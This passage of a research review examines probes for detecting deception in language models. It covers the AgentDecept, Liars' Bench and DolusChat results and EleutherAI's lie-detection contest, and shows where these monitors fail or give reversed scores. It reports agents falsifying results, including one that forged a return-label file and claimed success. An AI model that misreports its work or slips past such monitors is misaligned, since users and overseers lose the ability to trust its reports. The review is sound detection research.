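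One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned through reward to lie to every rival. On its conversations with rivals, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of only 0.006 for the true bit. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could therefore still be decoded, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

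The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, 700 instead of roughly 350, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two explanations. The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it instead of anything like a belief. Training on allies doesn't always lead to this failure. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models.

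These are truth probes, but the same ambiguity affects deception labels. In the RepEng data, dishonesty occurs together with the instruction to be dishonest, as does deception with the impostor role in Among Us. Labels can separate deception from the instruction or role only if the data include enough honest impostors, or enough models that told the truth despite an instruction to lie.

Jayabahu found another problem with comparing probes retrained for each condition. Across 14 system prompts for the same Llama 3.1 8B model, retraining the probe for each prompt gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once on a separate reference prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For the prompt with the largest gap, both probes had scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, so that check would not have shown which one to trust.

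### AgentDecept

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office and household tasks instead of games. The agents use simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo while facing pressures such as a notice from a manager, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. The benchmark has 477 tasks, derived from 257 originals.

Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled each run by comparing the agent's reports with a log of what the agent had seen and done. It first extracted claims and evidence with exact quotations, and a program checked that the quotations were real. It then judged the extracted evidence in a separate call, without seeing the full run. The researchers repeated this three times and required at least two votes to agree. This procedure combines the two kinds of labelling, since the evidence comes from records but a language model decides whether the report was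 misleading.

The labels describe what the agent reported, not what it intended. To label a run as concealment or evasive wording, the judge has to cite evidence that the agent already knew the omitted or obscured fact. Falsification requires only a claim that the log contradicts. An agent might write "all the emails are gone" in the same message as the command to delete them, before it could know the command would fail. The judge's instructions exclude innocent errors, and it ignores claims that the agent later corrects. But some of the remaining falsifications may be careless reports that the agent believed, and taking three votes doesn't remove an error that Gemini makes every time.

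Zhang and colleagues trained one probe for each kind of deception. The training data combined examples labelled by the judge with synthetic dialogues, which Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote to a specification because real examples of concealment and evasive wording were scarce. They tested the probes on real runs by Gemini agents, also labelled by the judge. The table gives the share of deceptive runs that the probes caught with the threshold set to allow a given false-positive rate.

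| Detector | Deceptive runs | Other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsification probe | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three probes | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it found only 21 of the 37 deceptive runs (56.8%) at the 2% setting and seven at the 1% setting. A few high-scoring honest runs barely affect an AUROC, but a strict threshold has to exceed almost all of their scores, and many deceptive runs then fall below it. With only 37 deceptive runs, the 56.8% detection rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 71%.

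The false-positive rates are shares of turns, whereas the detection rates are shares of whole runs. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 28% of non-deceptive runs would trigger one. The AUROC suggests that the real figure is much lower. If it compares whole runs by their highest score, the non-deceptive run scores higher in at most 2.1% of pairs of deceptive and non-deceptive runs. Every non-deceptive run that triggers the probe at the 2% setting scores higher than the 43.2% of deceptive runs that don't, so at most about 5% of non-deceptive runs can have triggered it (0.021/0.432). An experimenter using the probe would still need the exact figure, which can't be worked out from the per-turn rate.

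Gemini's activations are not public, so Zhang and colleagues fed each transcript to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and probed GLM as it read. GLM did not decide to send the misleading reports, had nothing to gain from them, and had no access to Gemini's internal state except through the text. If the probe detects a belief at all, it detects GLM's belief, as a reader, that the report conflicts with the log, not Gemini's belief that its own statement is false. Such a probe is useful for monitoring an agent whose internals are unavailable, but it can't detect a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

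The probe might also be detecting task failure rather than deception, since agents often misreport after something has gone wrong. In one task, agents had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it and reported success, which earned it a higher task-completion score. Comparing the probe's scores on pairs like this would show whether it distinguishes false reports from honest accounts of the same failure.

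### Testing probes on other kinds of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained and tested probes on labels from different sources. The training data combined standard examples with 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset that sorts lies into fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The tests came from Liars' Bench, which labels a response a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says without pressure.

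The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression probes that used DolusChat's fabrications and the activations of Mistral Small 3.1. The early layer is a fifth of the way through the model, and the later one is two-thirds of the way through. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on one half of the same test set and tested on the other.

| Test: what counts as a lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same test set (later layer) |
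| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuading a user of something false about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question with a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Random errors in the test labels can't explain the score of 0.13 unless most of the labels are effectively reversed. Given the score of 0.95 in the same row, the earlier formula limits the sum of *a* and *b* to about 0.10 in that dataset, unless nearly all its labels are reversed.

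This doesn't establish that the labels identify deception. A probe trained on the same dataset would also score well if the labels mainly separated refusals from helpful answers, and a model that denies hazardous knowledge may be refusing rather than deceiving. Smith and colleagues raised the same doubt about wrong answers to a question with a harmful purpose. The last column also comes from a slightly different probe, which reads activations after a follow-up question about deception, so that question may account for part of the gap.

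Moustafa and colleagues argue that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial made under safety pressure. The probe may instead have learned to detect confident assertion, which goes with lying in DolusChat and with honesty when the model admits to hazardous knowledge. The scores fit both explanations. A probe that scores 0.13 would score 0.87 if its output were reversed, but nobody would know to reverse it without labels from the new setting.

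Moustafa and colleagues initially left out omissions and exaggerations because the full truth is often unavailable. When they added these, no single kind of lie was the best training data for every test. Training on omissions worked best for the denials of hazardous knowledge, and training on a mixture of all three kinds was not the best choice for any test. They did no significance tests, so small differences between the kinds of lie may be noise.

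Other studies attribute much of the difference between probes to their training data. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes on characters who say false things, and found that the probes differed mainly in the composition of their training sets. Several had been presented as deception probes, although their labels effectively made them lie detectors. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with narrow training data could fail when the writing style changed. Training on more varied styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983. Style is therefore a less likely explanation for those scores, but training on more varied styles would not correct a label that marks the wrong statements.

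### What EleutherAI learned from a lie-detection contest

EleutherAI, an open AI research group, published a retrospective in 2026 on a contest called Aletheia's Quest, in which 19 teams built lie detectors. The labels followed the Liars' Bench method. EleutherAI points out that this method can label a statement a lie even when it misleads nobody. In one example, a model correctly says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg.

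EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, mostly on labelled data from the contest organisers. The probes often did well on that data but fell towards chance on the contest's tests. Afterwards, the team ran five fixed probes on a larger collection of deception datasets, and each gave significantly reversed scores on at least one dataset.

The contest entry kept a single probe. Its positive examples were cases where a model told to lie did so, and its negative examples were cases where a model given the same instruction stayed honest. The probe therefore could not rely on the instruction to tell the two apart, a possibility that neither RepEng nor the Among Us test rules out. But EleutherAI used the probe only when the transcript included tool use and another model had found no factual claims to check.

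That other model was a small judge that read the conversation without access to the suspect's activations. A detector based on the judge reached an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding signals from inside the suspect raised this only to 0.945. EleutherAI suspects that many of the contest's lies concerned general knowledge, so a detector could catch them by checking facts. If so, the labels reflected whether a statement was false more than whether the speaker disbelieved it.

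The team then tested whether a judge could identify lies in conversations that seemed to contain no evidence. They asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They attached the same reply to every question, in which the model apologises and says it doesn't know. The reply is false for the questions the model always got right and true for the others.

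Three judges achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, even though every reply was identical. Checking whether one of the judges could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too. When EleutherAI compared only questions that were alike in whether the judge could answer them, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from chance.

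A language-model game master could use the same shortcut when it labels a player's claim not to know something. The label would often be right for trivia but much less reliable for a fact that exists only in the game, because the game master's own knowledge would not indicate what the player had learned.

EleutherAI considers omissions and distorted reports in long tasks a large gap in current methods. The available definitions work best when a model makes a specific claim that researchers can compare with a belief they have already established. They work less well when an agent misleads its user by choosing which results to mention, because someone has to decide what it should have disclosed.

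The AgentDecept test provides little evidence about such cases, because the judge labelled all but two of its 39 deceptive runs as falsification. The score of 0.943 for all three kinds of deception is therefore mostly a score for false statements, and would hardly change if the probes missed every omission. Similarly, if a dataset contained only a few answers like the car seller's answer about its inspection, missing them would hardly change the score.

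### Training on cheap labels

None of these deception experiments compares better and worse labels for the same statements, so none directly measures how much label error harms a deception probe. Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped training labels to isolate the effect of bad ones, but they did this on other classification tasks, and random errors are the easier kind to overcome.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied more realistic errors. They fine-tuned Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to answer yes-or-no versions of common-sense and reading questions, and used its answers as weak labels. They then trained the larger Llama 3 8B on these weak labels, on correct labels, or on weak labels followed by correct ones. The test labels were always correct, so errors in the weak labels could affect training but not scoring.

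Mallen and Belrose assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents. The table shows their basic method's average accuracy on three datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The method trains on any weak labels first and then on any correct ones. Each row uses the mix of labels that worked best at that budget. Adding two labelled examples to the prompt raised accuracy for most budgets, by up to five percentage points.

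| Labelling budget | Accuracy with the best mix | Share of labels that were weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, ten weak labels helped more than one correct label. With more money, a mix of weak and correct labels worked better, and eventually correct labels alone worked best. At $257, buying the correct labels for the examples the partly trained model was least certain about added another two percentage points, although this difference is within the variation between runs.

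Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the weak labels were 70.2% accurate. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten correct examples, the minimum its fine-tuning service would accept. Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which adding weak labels helped it.

The measured results apply to fine-tuned classifiers on ordinary language tasks, not to linear probes for deception. Llama had probably already learned many of the right answers, and even faulty labels could teach it which kind of answer to give. Researchers still dispute whether a model has an equally clear internal distinction between honest and deceptive statements. The small model's errors were also spread across many questions, whereas a rule-based detector may mislabel every true but misleading statement in the dataset.

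An experimenter could still try the same approach with game transcripts, by training a probe on a rule's labels and then on a smaller set that people had checked. Having people check the statements that the first probe classifies with low confidence might waste much of their effort, because a probe trained on the rule's labels could misclassify misleading truths with high confidence. It would be better to start with statements that the rule and a game master label differently, along with a random sample of those they label the same way.
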